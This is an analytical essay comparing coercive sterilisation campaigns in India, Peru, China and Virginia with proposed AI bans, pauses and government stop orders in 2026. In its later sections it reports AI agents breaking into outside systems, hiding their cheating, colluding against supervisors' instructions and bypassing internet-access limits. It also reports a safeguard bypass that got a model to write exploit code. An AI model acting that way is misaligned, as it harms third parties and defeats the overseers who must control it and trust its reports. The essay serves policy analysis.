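India's wheat harvest more than doubled between 1965 and 1972 as farmers adopted short-stemmed varieties, fertiliser and irrigation, a change known as the Green Revolution. By 1980 the country was feeding over 150 million more people than in 1968, although many were still malnourished. According to PaperBackSwap, Ehrlich later conceded that he had underestimated the Green Revolution, but said that falling birth rates, which his book had called for, had also helped prevent famine. Forty years on, Ehrlich and his wife Anne still thought the book useful "despite its flaws".

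Birth rates fell too. Women around the world had about five children on average in the late 1960s and about three by the mid-1990s, and they have fewer than two and a half today. Some of that decline happened in countries that used compulsion, but most countries never did.

Judging the forecast only by what happened would be unfair. In 1966, after two failed monsoons, India imported about ten million tonnes of grain, and a sensible official could well have feared that the next drought would be worse. But even someone who fully believed Ehrlich had little reason to think that sterilisation would prevent the deaths he predicted for the 1970s, because almost everyone who would need food in that decade was already alive. Preventing births could only help avert later famines, for which the forecast was much less certain and there was more time to try something else.

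### How the campaign worked

On 25 June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government declared a state of emergency. A court had convicted her of breaking election law, and her opponents were demanding that she resign. The government jailed many of them and censored the press. In April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that prisoners held without trial could not ask a judge to release them. According to EBSCO, good weather produced unusually large harvests during the Emergency, so there was no famine to justify these measures.

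India had run a family planning programme since 1952, and had set targets and paid patients for years before 1975. Indian History Collective reproduces an argument that the Emergency as a whole grew out of the state Indira Gandhi had inherited. She and her officials used the existing clinics and targets at a time when hardly anybody could safely object.

In April 1976 the government announced a new population policy that tied part of states' central funding to their family planning results and left states free to make sterilisation compulsory. Maharashtra's legislature passed a bill requiring sterilisation for parents of three children, but the bill never became law. No statute therefore required anyone to be sterilised, and officials could keep calling the programme voluntary.

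In November 1976, parliament passed the Forty-second Amendment to the constitution, giving itself the power to make laws on population control, an area in which the states had previously taken the lead. The amendment took effect in January 1977, months after the campaign had peaked. It also included a sensible incentive that required no surgery, freezing each state's share of seats in parliament so that a state wouldn't lose influence by having fewer children.

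The prime minister's son Sanjay, who held no government office, was the man most responsible for the campaign. According to an account quoted in *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, he gave each state's chief minister a sterilisation quota, and successful commissioners won gold medals. The ministers passed their quotas down to district officials, who passed them on to teachers, clerks and policemen. Some employees received no pay or promotion until they had been sterilised or had persuaded enough others to be. Drivers and rickshaw pullers needed a sterilisation certificate to renew a licence. Schools held back pupils whose parents had not had the operation.

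Scroll.in reports that Delhi's lieutenant governor ordered free hospitals to charge patients who had no sterilisation certificate. A man who needed medicine but could not afford the fee had little choice but to be sterilised. Elsewhere, police took people from bus stops and railway stations. In November 1976 they surrounded Uttawar, a mostly Muslim village south of Delhi, rounded up the men and took many of them away to be sterilised.

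The quotas explain much of the cruelty. Suppose a teacher will lose his salary unless he brings in five people for sterilisation, and he has found four. He has no reason to care whether the fifth is a father of six, a bachelor or a widower of 70, but he has a strong reason to choose someone who can't easily refuse. Beggars, prisoners and labourers sleeping on the pavement were the easiest to take. The quotas also worked against the programme's stated purpose, because officials could meet them by sterilising people like the widower, which would do nothing to lower the birth rate.

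After the Emergency, a new government appointed a commission of inquiry under J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice. The commission found that 10.7 million sterilisations were carried out over two years against a target of 6.74 million, according to Deccan Herald's *Over 1.07 cr sterilised during Emergency, exceeding target of 67.4 lakh* (2025). Almost all of the excess came in the second year, when officials reported more than 8 million sterilisations against a target of about 4.3 million. Davidson Gwatkin's *Political Will and Family Planning* (1979) puts the number for September 1976 alone at 1.7 million, as many as in an average year of the previous decade.

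The commission also received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised, according to a government answer to the Lok Sabha (2025), the lower house of parliament. The deaths come to about one in 6,000 operations. Both counts are probably too low, since a homeless man seized by police was unlikely to file a complaint, and a family might not have known where to report a death. Nobody knows how many of the 10.7 million people sterilised wanted the operation, though some certainly did, because over a million Indians a year had been choosing it before the Emergency, often for a small payment.

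These people had less protection than Carrie Buck in one respect, because she had a hearing and a man picked up at a bus stop did not. Newspapers were censored, so he might not learn that the same thing was happening in the next district. The campaign also failed to meet Hardin's requirement, since voters had not agreed to it and anyone organising against it risked prison.

The government justified mass sterilisation as an attack on poverty. Williams (2014), in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, uses the Shah Commission's archive to examine why family planning became so central to the Emergency. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* summarises the official logic as a circle in which poverty causes overpopulation and overpopulation makes poverty worse. If that is right, a government could break the circle by reducing either one. Officials may have concentrated on sterilisation partly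 because operations were much easier to count than improvements in people's lives.

### Did foreign donors require it?

*Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* claims that President Lyndon Johnson made American aid conditional on India "sterilizing lots of people", and that in 1975 the World Bank demanded more sterilisations before it would help. If so, much of the responsibility would lie with foreigners whom Indians could not vote out.

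The evidence supports a weaker claim, that President Lyndon Johnson used food aid to press India on farming and family planning during the droughts of the mid-1960s. He released grain in small shipments and used the delays as leverage. *Fatal Misconception* (2008), Matthew Connelly's history of population control, describes this pressure. But Johnson applied it almost ten years before the Emergency, while India was mainly promoting the intrauterine device, which a doctor can remove. Washington also suspended much of its aid during India's 1971 war with Pakistan, so it had less to withhold by 1975.

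The World Bank had been lending India money for family planning since 1972. Its president, Robert McNamara, visited in November 1976, when the round-ups were under way, and praised the government's determination. His praise shows that he approved of the campaign, but not that he had made it a condition of a loan. His approval probably made Indian critics easier to ignore. The claim about Johnson is exaggerated, and the claim about the Bank is unproven, though it may be true, since lenders can apply pressure without writing it down.

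### The election of 1977

In January 1977 Indira Gandhi unexpectedly called an election, and in March her Congress party lost power for the first time since independence. It lost every seat in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, two northern states with 139 seats between them, but won most of those in the south, where officials had generally used less force. EBSCO considers the forced sterilisations decisive, but this is hard to confirm because the mass arrests and slum clearances had also been worse in the north.

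Voters therefore stopped the campaign about 20 months after the Emergency began, while Virginia's law lasted 50 years. The Indian campaign probably ended sooner mainly because it threatened millions of ordinary men with families and votes, whereas Virginia's victims were a few thousand patients in institutions. But Indians could vote the government out only because Gandhi, who had already postponed one election, decided to hold this one. The new government could dismiss the officials responsible, but few of the sterilised villagers could reach a surgeon able to reverse the operation.

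Trust in family planning collapsed as well. The new government renamed the programme "family welfare" and promised to make it voluntary. Sterilisations fell from more than eight million to under one million in a year. Gulhati, a World Bank economist writing in a personal capacity, says in *India's Population Policy* that the programme "suffered a major setback" and that new initiatives would have to wait. The damage may have spread to other kinds of medicine. In *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*, Pelras and Renk (2022) link the campaign to lower vaccination rates afterwards.

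Politicians were now afraid to approach men, so they turned to women, even though sterilisation is riskier for women. About three quarters of the people sterilised in 1976–77 were men. By 2015–16, 36 per cent of couples relied on female sterilisation and 0.3 per cent on male sterilisation, according to a national survey cited by Outlook India.

### Peru and China

Peru's campaign rested on a 1995 law in which Congress legalised sterilisation as a method of birth control. President Alberto Fujimori, who had shut down an earlier Congress by force in 1992, presented the law as a victory for poor women. The country's human rights ombudsman counted roughly 272,000 women and 22,000 men sterilised between 1996 and 2001. Some had asked for the operation, but health workers on short contracts had monthly quotas to meet. In the Andes, some workers got signatures from Quechua-speaking women who couldn't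 read the Spanish forms, or threatened to withhold food aid. The campaign began to shrink in 1998, after the lawyer Giulia Tamayo and the ombudsman had collected testimony and Mamérita Mestanza had died following an operation that officials had pressured her to have. Fujimori fled the country in 2000. Unlike India during the Emergency, Peru still had journalists and an ombudsman who could investigate while the campaign was going on, and they limited it without waiting for an election.

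China's Communist Party adopted the one-child policy without a popular vote and announced it in an open letter to its members in September 1980. A missile scientist, Song Jian, had projected that the population could pass four billion within a century if women went on having three children each. Local officials received birth quotas and could lose a promotion if they exceeded them. They fined parents, forced women to have abortions and in 1983 alone oversaw more than 20 million sterilisations. The next year the Party began to make more exceptions for rural couples, who had fiercely resisted the policy, but it kept the basic rule until the end of 2015. By then the leadership worried about having too few workers to support the old. Many demographers had pointed out this problem years earlier, but the government employed many people to enforce the policy and collected large sums in fines. Families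 may now have three children, but the birth rate is lower than it was under the one-child policy.

### Did compulsion achieve more than persuasion?

India's official surveys show fertility falling from about 4.7 children per woman in 1976 to 4.3 in 1978. It then stayed between 4.3 and 4.5 until the mid-1980s. The sterilisations probably caused part of the initial drop, but the programme also frightened people away from clinics, which may have reversed much of that drop later. Indian women now have about two children each, and the country reached that level without another campaign on the scale of 1976.

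Most of the fall in China's fertility, the best example for supporters of compulsion, came before the one-child policy began. Chinese women had nearly six children each in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979. The government was already campaigning for later marriage and smaller families, and that campaign was coercive in places, so the earlier fall was not entirely voluntary either. Sen pointed out that fertility in the Indian state of Kerala fell from 3.0 in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991, while China's fell from 2.8 to 2.0. Kerala had no one-child rule, but most of its women could read. Thailand went from about six children per woman in the 1960s to about two by the early 1990s, mainly by making contraceptives cheap and easy to get.

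Thailand and Kerala differed from China and northern India in many ways, which may make the comparison unfair. A trial in Matlab, a poor rural district of Bangladesh, largely avoids this problem because it compared similar villages. From October 1977, local women visited homes in about 70 villages every two weeks, offering a choice of contraceptives and help with side effects, while the other villages received only the ordinary government service. Within 18 months, the share of married women using contraception in the visited villages had risen from under 10 per cent to about a third. Fertility there was soon about a quarter lower than in the other villages.

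The Matlab service was expensive per woman reached, and the economist Lant Pritchett argued in 1994 that fertility depends much more on how many children people want than on family planning programmes. If he is right, schooling, higher incomes and lower child mortality caused most of the voluntary declines, and a government can improve all three without coercing parents. The case for compulsory programmes would also be weaker, since fertility would have fallen anyway as people came to want fewer children.

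Bangladesh later extended home visits to the rest of the country. It too paid people to be sterilised, and in the 1980s some officials reportedly withheld food from women who refused, so its programme was not entirely voluntary. But it never attempted anything like India's round-ups. In the mid-1970s, Bangladeshi women had more than six children on average, more than one child above the Indian average. By the mid-1990s, the average was about three and a half in both countries, although Bangladesh was still poorer.

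## How far the history of sterilisation applies to AI controls

The American and Indian sterilisation campaigns both began with forecasts of disaster, and so does the proposal to ban superintelligence. Whether this likeness counts against the ban depends on how far an atrocity should discredit later ideas that resemble it. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses that question in *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, a 2023 dialogue about eugenics and environmentalism. The dialogue doesn't mention AI, so the comparison with AI controls needs its own defence.

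### Ideas that stand near an atrocity

In Alexander's dialogue, Beroe proposes eugenics without force, through sperm banks for gifted donors, payments to talented people who have children, and free contraception. Adraste replies that Francis Galton also wanted eugenics to be voluntary, and that people agreed with him and then did something coercive and horrifying. She would rather nobody thought about eugenics at all.

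Beroe replies that this would condemn far more than eugenics. By Alexander's count, Galton's ideas led to several hundred thousand forced sterilisations, although he did not support them, and Paul Ehrlich's led to several million with Ehrlich's support. If movements are responsible for what their members did, environmentalism should be about ten times as discredited as eugenics, yet few people think whale conservation leads to forced sterilisation. Hardly any movement would survive this test. Democracy would fail because elected legislatures passed most of the sterilisation laws, and free enterprise would fail because of the slave trade.

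Adraste argues that some slippery-slope worries are justified, and that anyone who proposes giving absolute power to a kindly dictator should have to explain why it won't end as it has before. Beroe concedes that past atrocities cast "deontological shadows", meaning that people sensibly rule out whole classes of action that have often ended badly, even when a new case looks good. But she thinks people should rarely rule out speech, belief or opinion in this way, because a society that bans those can no longer correct itself. Alexander says he agrees with her about this.

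If he is right, people may campaign for a permanent AI ban without having to answer for Virginia's sterilisations, and others may campaign against it without being treated as accomplices to extinction. His conclusion counts more strongly against controls that restrict inquiry. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid research into cheaper ways of training AI. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Read literally, the pause would stop a safety researcher from altering a large model to find out why it deceives people, even though such experiments might show whether the pause is needed. The EU's AI Act, which controls access to the market, does not restrict them.

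Adraste might also see a slippery slope in the record of AI proposals. The bill Sanders introduced in March 2026 to halt data centres quotes two earlier appeals in its findings (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*). One, from 2023, called for laboratories to pause for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't pause quickly. The other is the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition, with two conditions for lifting it. By September Sanders wanted a ban with no conditions. The 2023 appeal has the same form as Ehrlich's call for compulsion if voluntary methods fail. But seat-belt laws have that form too, and the demands may have grown because the evidence grew.

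In a footnote, a third speaker, Coria, defends Ehrlich. She argues that he had good reason to expect a catastrophe and that he took his case to governments, which is how societies decide when to override people's rights. She thinks he was "stupid but not evil". Beroe objects that her argument could justify anything. Alexander also rejects Coria's conclusion, but admits he finds it hard to say where to stop between her position and a state that does almost nothing.

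The dates also weaken Coria's defence. India harvested a record wheat crop in the spring of 1968, the year Ehrlich's book came out, and issued a postage stamp to celebrate the harvest. The sterilisation campaign peaked eight years later, when the government's opponents were in jail. Even if Ehrlich's fear was reasonable when he wrote, India's officials had eight more years of harvests to consider by then, and without free debate nobody could make them do so.

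Congress may soon face the same problem of acting on an old forecast. Democrats won both houses on 3 November 2026, and The Standard reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda on the first day. If Congress passes them, it should base its decision on what people know about AI at the time of the vote.

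### What an analogy has to show

In an argument from analogy, we notice that two things share some features and infer that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other. The inference is only as strong as the connection between the shared features and the further one. Virginia's sterilisation law and the Sanders and Casar bill both rely on official boards, but pilot licensing does too, so this similarity alone is weak evidence that the bill shares the law's faults.

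People can draw two conclusions from the history of sterilisation. One is that a compulsory AI ban would wrong people as sterilisation did. This requires that the ban do something comparable to them, and the differences between the two measures mostly weaken it. The other is that approval by legislators, judges and scientists is weak evidence that a measure is right, since all three approved of sterilisation. This requires only that people decide about AI in a similar way, and the similarities between the measures mostly support it.

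### Bodies, targets and repeal

If Virginia had instead forbidden Carrie Buck to open a bakery, on the same worthless evidence and with the same treacherous lawyer representing her, she would have suffered an injustice, but historians would not rank it among the century's atrocities. Most of the horror therefore comes from what the surgeon did to her body. None of the AI proposals would do anything like that. The Sanders and Casar bill would imprison people, but a developer could avoid prison by not building the forbidden system, whereas there was no rule Buck could have obeyed to avoid the operation.

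The main targets are also much better able to defend themselves. A large AI company would not unknowingly hire a lawyer who wanted to lose. But the bill also covers people with less power than the oligarchs its sponsors talk about. Employees who make no decisions could be barred from the industry for ten years if they broke the law, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. And if ITIF is right that more capable AI would speed up medical research, patients would bear part of the burden. Unlike Carrie Buck's sister, who eventually found out what her doctors had done, a patient who would have recovered in 2040 with a drug discovered by AI will never know that she was harmed, so she can't sue.

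Preventing someone from developing a cure is still different from injuring the patient, though the difference is little comfort to the patient. The people with the least power over these laws may live abroad. Sanders's data-centre bill would block exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to Congress.wiki, so a hospital in Ghana could be affected without having any representation in the US Senate. An order under the FRONTIER Act would suspend a particular model, so most of the burden would fall on the developer and its customers.

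The simplest difference is how much repeal can undo. Undoing the superintelligence ban would take another act of Congress, as Landes stresses in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, but that is easier than rejoining a woman's fallopian tubes. The bill's closest equivalent to an irreversible injury is what its sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk describes as forcing a company to dissolve and never do business again. After repeal, the company's engineers and investors could still start another one unless a court had barred them. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act depends on destroying the system it stops, so a mistake under either would be easier to undo.

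In 1927 the danger of "feeble-minded" parents was in dispute, as the danger of superintelligence is today. Officials and many doctors were on one side, and a growing number of geneticists were on the other. The biologist Raymond Pearl, who had once supported eugenics, attacked its science in a magazine article six months after the Supreme Court ruled against Buck. Science has since refuted the eugenicists, and much of the contrast with AI comes from that hindsight. Nobody can yet say whether today's AI experts will turn out to resemble the eugenicists or their critics, so the refutation of eugenics counts neither for an AI ban nor against it.

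### Forecasts, foreign pressure and elastic terms

The three most sweeping proposals (the Sanders and Casar bill, the Future of Life Institute's prohibition and MIRI's treaty) rest on the forecast of a catastrophe that has never happened. Flood walls are also built on forecasts, but engineers have records of earlier floods. The FRONTIER Act requires an official to find an imminent risk in a particular model, and the Kill Switch Act is triggered by an incident. Both depend much less on forecasts, which makes them less like the sterilisation laws but also less useful if the forecast of catastrophe is right.

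Pressure on other countries is a clearer similarity. The first summary by Sanders and Casar lists export controls among the ways to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world", and the data-centre bill would withhold hardware until other countries passed similar laws. President Johnson similarly withheld grain to press India on family planning. Withholding chips is milder than withholding food during a drought. The harm principle also allows more pressure here than in Johnson's case, because a superintelligence built in another country might endanger people in the United States, whereas an Indian family's fourth child did not. The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for a prohibition without proposing any such pressure.

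Officials stretched the word "feeble-minded" to cover women who had children outside marriage. The definition of superintelligence could be stretched too, and a columnist in Blaze Media's *Bern notice* fears that a department with power over which systems may proceed would use that power politically. A numerical threshold can also move. Every year, the head of the new department would adjust the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations, and would have an honest reason to lower it as training methods improved. At the slowest rate of improvement in the estimates that Barnett cites, a factor of three a year, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, over ten years to keep covering equally capable systems. That would bring it to about 1.7 × 10^20 operations, which a single H100 chip can perform in roughly five days. The rule would then apply to anyone with one such chip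 instead of only a few giant companies, even if no official had stretched a definition.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025, guards against this. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Secretary of Energy could change the definition only with Congress's approval, according to CongressDocket. But it also counts "significant erosion of civil liberties or markets" as an adverse AI incident, and that wording might cover a chatbot that put travel agents out of business.

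Penalties also tend to grow when people evade a rule. Indian officials began with payments, moved on to withholding salaries and licences, and ended with police round-ups. The Senate bill would fine companies at least $1 million for each day they failed to comply (Legisletter's *S. 2938*), or at least $365 million a year. Sanders and Casar write in their release in the Orlando Advocate that the AI industry is investing hundreds of billions of dollars, so a rich company might simply pay the fine. Legislators would then have to raise it or threaten prison, as the Sanders and Casar bill does from the start. Cambridge could fine Henning Jacobson $5 and leave him unvaccinated because one unvaccinated pastor did not ruin the policy. But a superintelligence ban that fails if one developer escapes it could not let a company pay a fine and carry on.

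The likeness is limited, however, because India punished teachers who missed a quota and sick men who needed medicine, whereas the American bills punish people who break the rules or try to evade them. It would be a bad sign if a later AI law fined electricity companies for reporting too few suspicious customers.

### Whether AI experts deserve more trust

Justice Holmes had expert evidence from only one side, because Buck's lawyer called no experts. Nine years later a committee of the American Neurological Association reviewed the evidence and found no sound basis for compulsory sterilisation. Experts also disagreed in the 1960s. The economist Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that a growing population pushes farmers to adopt more productive methods, three years before Ehrlich announced that nothing could be done. In both periods, experts seemed to agree partly because of which ones officials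 listened to.

Disagreement about AI is much easier to see. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5 per cent when the question asked about AI advances causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 10 per cent when it specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is a special case of it, so these estimates are rough. Different researchers answered the two questions, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a reason to be wary of basing a law on the difference between 5 and 10 per cent.

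A forecasting tournament in 2022 found an even wider spread. The median specialist on AI risk put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of argument, with prizes for persuasion, barely narrowed the gap. The superforecasters had better records on ordinary questions, but they gave AI only about a 2 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave it about 9 per cent. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but that does not show that their extinction forecasts were wrong.

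Endorsements of the ban by AI company employees are weaker evidence than a survey, because nobody knows how many of their colleagues would have refused to endorse it. The employees' statements are also more cautious than Ehrlich's. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". That uncertainty supports stopping for as long as it lasts. Even Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is not an endorsement of a permanent ban.

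The interests of people who call for AI controls tend to make their warnings more credible. Albert Priddy's Colony saved money by sterilising patients, whereas an engineer who supports a ban on his employer's plans may lose his job. This is less true of nonprofits that raise money by warning about AI, and of companies that call their own products dangerous, since they are also telling investors that those products are powerful.

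The incidents of 2026 are better evidence than anyone's estimate. MeriTalk lists one at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at Meta. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and reached four other public services, Anthropic's got into the real systems of three organisations, and Meta's hacked another company. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. These reports came largely from companies that had good reason to wish the incidents hadn't happened, whereas the eugenicists' family histories came from people who were looking for hereditary defects.

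The less likely the incidents would be if the pessimists were wrong, the more they should change someone's mind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence, and that an incident like these is twice as likely if they would as if they would not. One incident raises her estimate to 2/(2 + 9), or about 18 per cent. Treating all five as independent would be a serious mistake. She would multiply the odds by two five times and arrive at 32/(32 + 9), or 78 per cent, even though the companies train their models in similar ways and at least some of the incidents had a mundane common cause, such as a test that somebody had wrongly connected to the internet. The incidents are strong evidence that present systems sometimes break out and conceal it, but much weaker evidence that a later system would do so permanently.

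Experts who say that AI is hard to control therefore deserve more trust than Laughlin did on heredity or Ehrlich did on famine. But they have given legislators little more than an honest range of guesses about the probability of extinction.

### Reversing the comparison

A supporter of the ban can argue that releasing a superintelligence, rather than banning it, resembles compulsory sterilisation. On this view, a company that released one would do something permanent to eight billion people without their consent, because a few confident experts thought it would benefit mankind. The ban would prevent this and leave those people as they are.

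Stated this broadly, the claim would also apply to Johannes Gutenberg, who changed the life of everyone in Europe without asking them, yet no sensible person thinks he was like a eugenicist. People who disliked printed books could ignore them for some time, and most of the consequences depended on later choices by readers, publishers and governments. An ordinary chatbot is similar, and the company that runs it can also withdraw it, so it is neither as permanent nor as coercive as forced sterilisation.

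Publishing the weights of a dangerous model, or letting a system escape during training, is much closer to sterilisation than AI controls are. The people affected could not refuse, and no later vote could reverse the release or escape. Anyone the AI killed would lose more than Carrie Buck did when Virginia's surgeons sterilised her. Both cases have the features that made sterilisation so bad, except that no official claims the right to impose them.

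Two differences remain. An AI executive has some reason to be careful because she has to live in the same world as everyone else, whereas no Virginia legislator expected to be sterilised. The executive's share of the profits may still lead her to accept a risk that other people would refuse. The developer also doesn't single anyone out as unfit, which removes the insult but does little to reduce the danger.

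Government involvement can make the comparison closer. President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in" (Common Dreams), and his Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing before a release. If a system then caused a disaster, officials could not call it a private accident that they had merely failed to foresee. But encouraging a company falls short of ordering a surgeon to operate. The reversed comparison, like the original, also depends on whether the feared system is dangerous. If it is safe, releasing it resembles introducing Gutenberg's press, and the ban is what is imposed on people.

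### Lessons for an AI law

The history of sterilisation gives legislators a reason to pay someone to argue against them. Virginia's procedure looked fair, but Buck's lawyer was working for the other side. A hearing on an AI ban should include an independent advocate for the patients and small developers whom the ban would harm, and a hearing on a dangerous release should include one for the public. Neither the regulator nor the company should choose the advocate.

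A law's supporters should also state what they expect to happen and by when. Ehrlich gave dates, so people can tell that he was wrong, but he extended them as they approached. When asked in 2015 whether he still agreed with everything in the book, he said that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today". Researchers also need permission to look for evidence against the forecast, so a pause should exempt experiments that alter a model to study or repair it.

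An AI ban would look more like the sterilisation laws if much more capable systems ran for years without serious incidents while the ban's defenders kept moving back the predicted date of disaster, or if the department started prosecuting people whose systems threatened nobody. It would look less like those laws if independent teams, using tests with no accidental route to the internet, found that more capable models broke out of the test environment and hid it more often. The case against releases would weaken if engineers found a dependable way to recall a system after strangers had copied it. It would become very strong if a system had already copied itself to places where its developer could not find it.

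## Who may decide for everyone

Evidence that an AI system is dangerous can show that someone should stop it, but not who has the right to do so. In 2026, company executives and a few federal officials made most of the decisions to stop AI systems, and Congress had given neither group a power designed for that purpose.

### Companies that stop themselves

A company can halt its own work without anyone's permission. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it paused much of the work on its most capable models because another agent had bypassed limits on its internet access. It said it would resume training once it was confident in its new safeguards. These pauses applied only to OpenAI, so they raise no question about its right to make rules for others, though nobody outside the company had a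 say in when they would end.

A company can also take back a promise to pause. Anthropic used to pledge that it would stop development if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and it now promises to pause only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. The reason has some merit, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if two companies with this policy are level, neither has to stop, even though the pressure to cut corners is greatest in a close race.

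Some of the people who build these systems have asked for others to share the decision. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). In September, Amodei proposed in an essay that outside evaluators work inside the companies and that developers coordinate checkpoints as their systems become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day.

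Four chief executives who agree on a speed for the whole industry would be more effective than one who slows down alone, but would have no better claim to authority, because they answer mainly to their boards and investors. A start-up that had no part in the agreement could fairly call it a cartel, and competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit production, however good their reasons. OpenAI seems to accept the underlying point, since its paper *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that choices about advanced AI "should be made through democratic processes".

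### The order of 12 June

In the clearest case of a government stopping a leading AI system, the stoppage lasted 19 days. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests) to stop people using it for cyberattacks.

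Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter the company received from the Commerce Department on 12 June. The letter ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. By its account, hundreds of millions of people lost access.

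The company also complained that the government had given it no written details of the danger, only a spoken account of a way around Fable's safeguards. The technique came from researchers at Amazon, who had used it to get Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code.

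*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports a different account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Both accounts come from interested parties. The government's case is somewhat stronger because Amazon, as a major investor in Anthropic, had little reason to invent a problem with Anthropic's product. But officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which counts against the government.

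The government was also already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February and March it had labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain, told federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. A federal judge later called the government's record of reasons for those measures "slim", in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This does not prove that the June order was a punishment. But a government that wants people to believe it is acting on evidence should not act in secret against a company it is already fighting.

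### A doubtful legal basis

The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce often sends private letters telling companies they now need a licence for certain exports, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June, which let lawyers examine the rules it cited.

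They found that the order fit the two provisions poorly. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, one concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The order covered nearly every foreigner, including a Canadian nurse asking for help with a spreadsheet. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

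It is also unclear whether using Fable counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as one. But a Fable user receives answers, while the model stays on the company's servers. The same rules exclude the runnable form of an ordinary program, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the original code from it. The government's best reply is that a rival could collect enough of Fable's answers to train an imitation, which Anthropic accuses foreign laboratories of doing. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely, and Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover them.

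Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded every power the government might claim (War on the Rocks). It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The order's short duration limited the damage, but it also meant that no judge decided whether the order was lawful, so officials can rely on the same legal theory again.

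The government restored access in stages, starting on 26 June, when it allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, although the classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models. Perez approves of the staged return because the laws he studied almost never provide for restarting a system.

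Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Earlier that month, Amodei had proposed such a power in an essay on AI policy, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. A company that expects to pass an assessment has some reason to want one, since it may keep out weaker competitors. But the proposal would also have restrained the government that stopped Anthropic's model.

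Measured against the conditions that human rights lawyers set for restrictions, the order did badly on published law, equal treatment and independent review, but fairly well on duration. Anthropic's customers lost less than three weeks to a mistaken order, and the company could switch everything back on. The faults in the procedure would have mattered far more if the same officials had used it to have the models deleted.

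The president answers to American voters, which gives his officials a better claim to decide than a company's directors. But the order targeted foreigners, who can't vote him out, and it affected American customers only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreign ones.

### Voluntary agreements with the government

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the scheme covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order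 on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, an earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days, but companies objected that this would delay their products.

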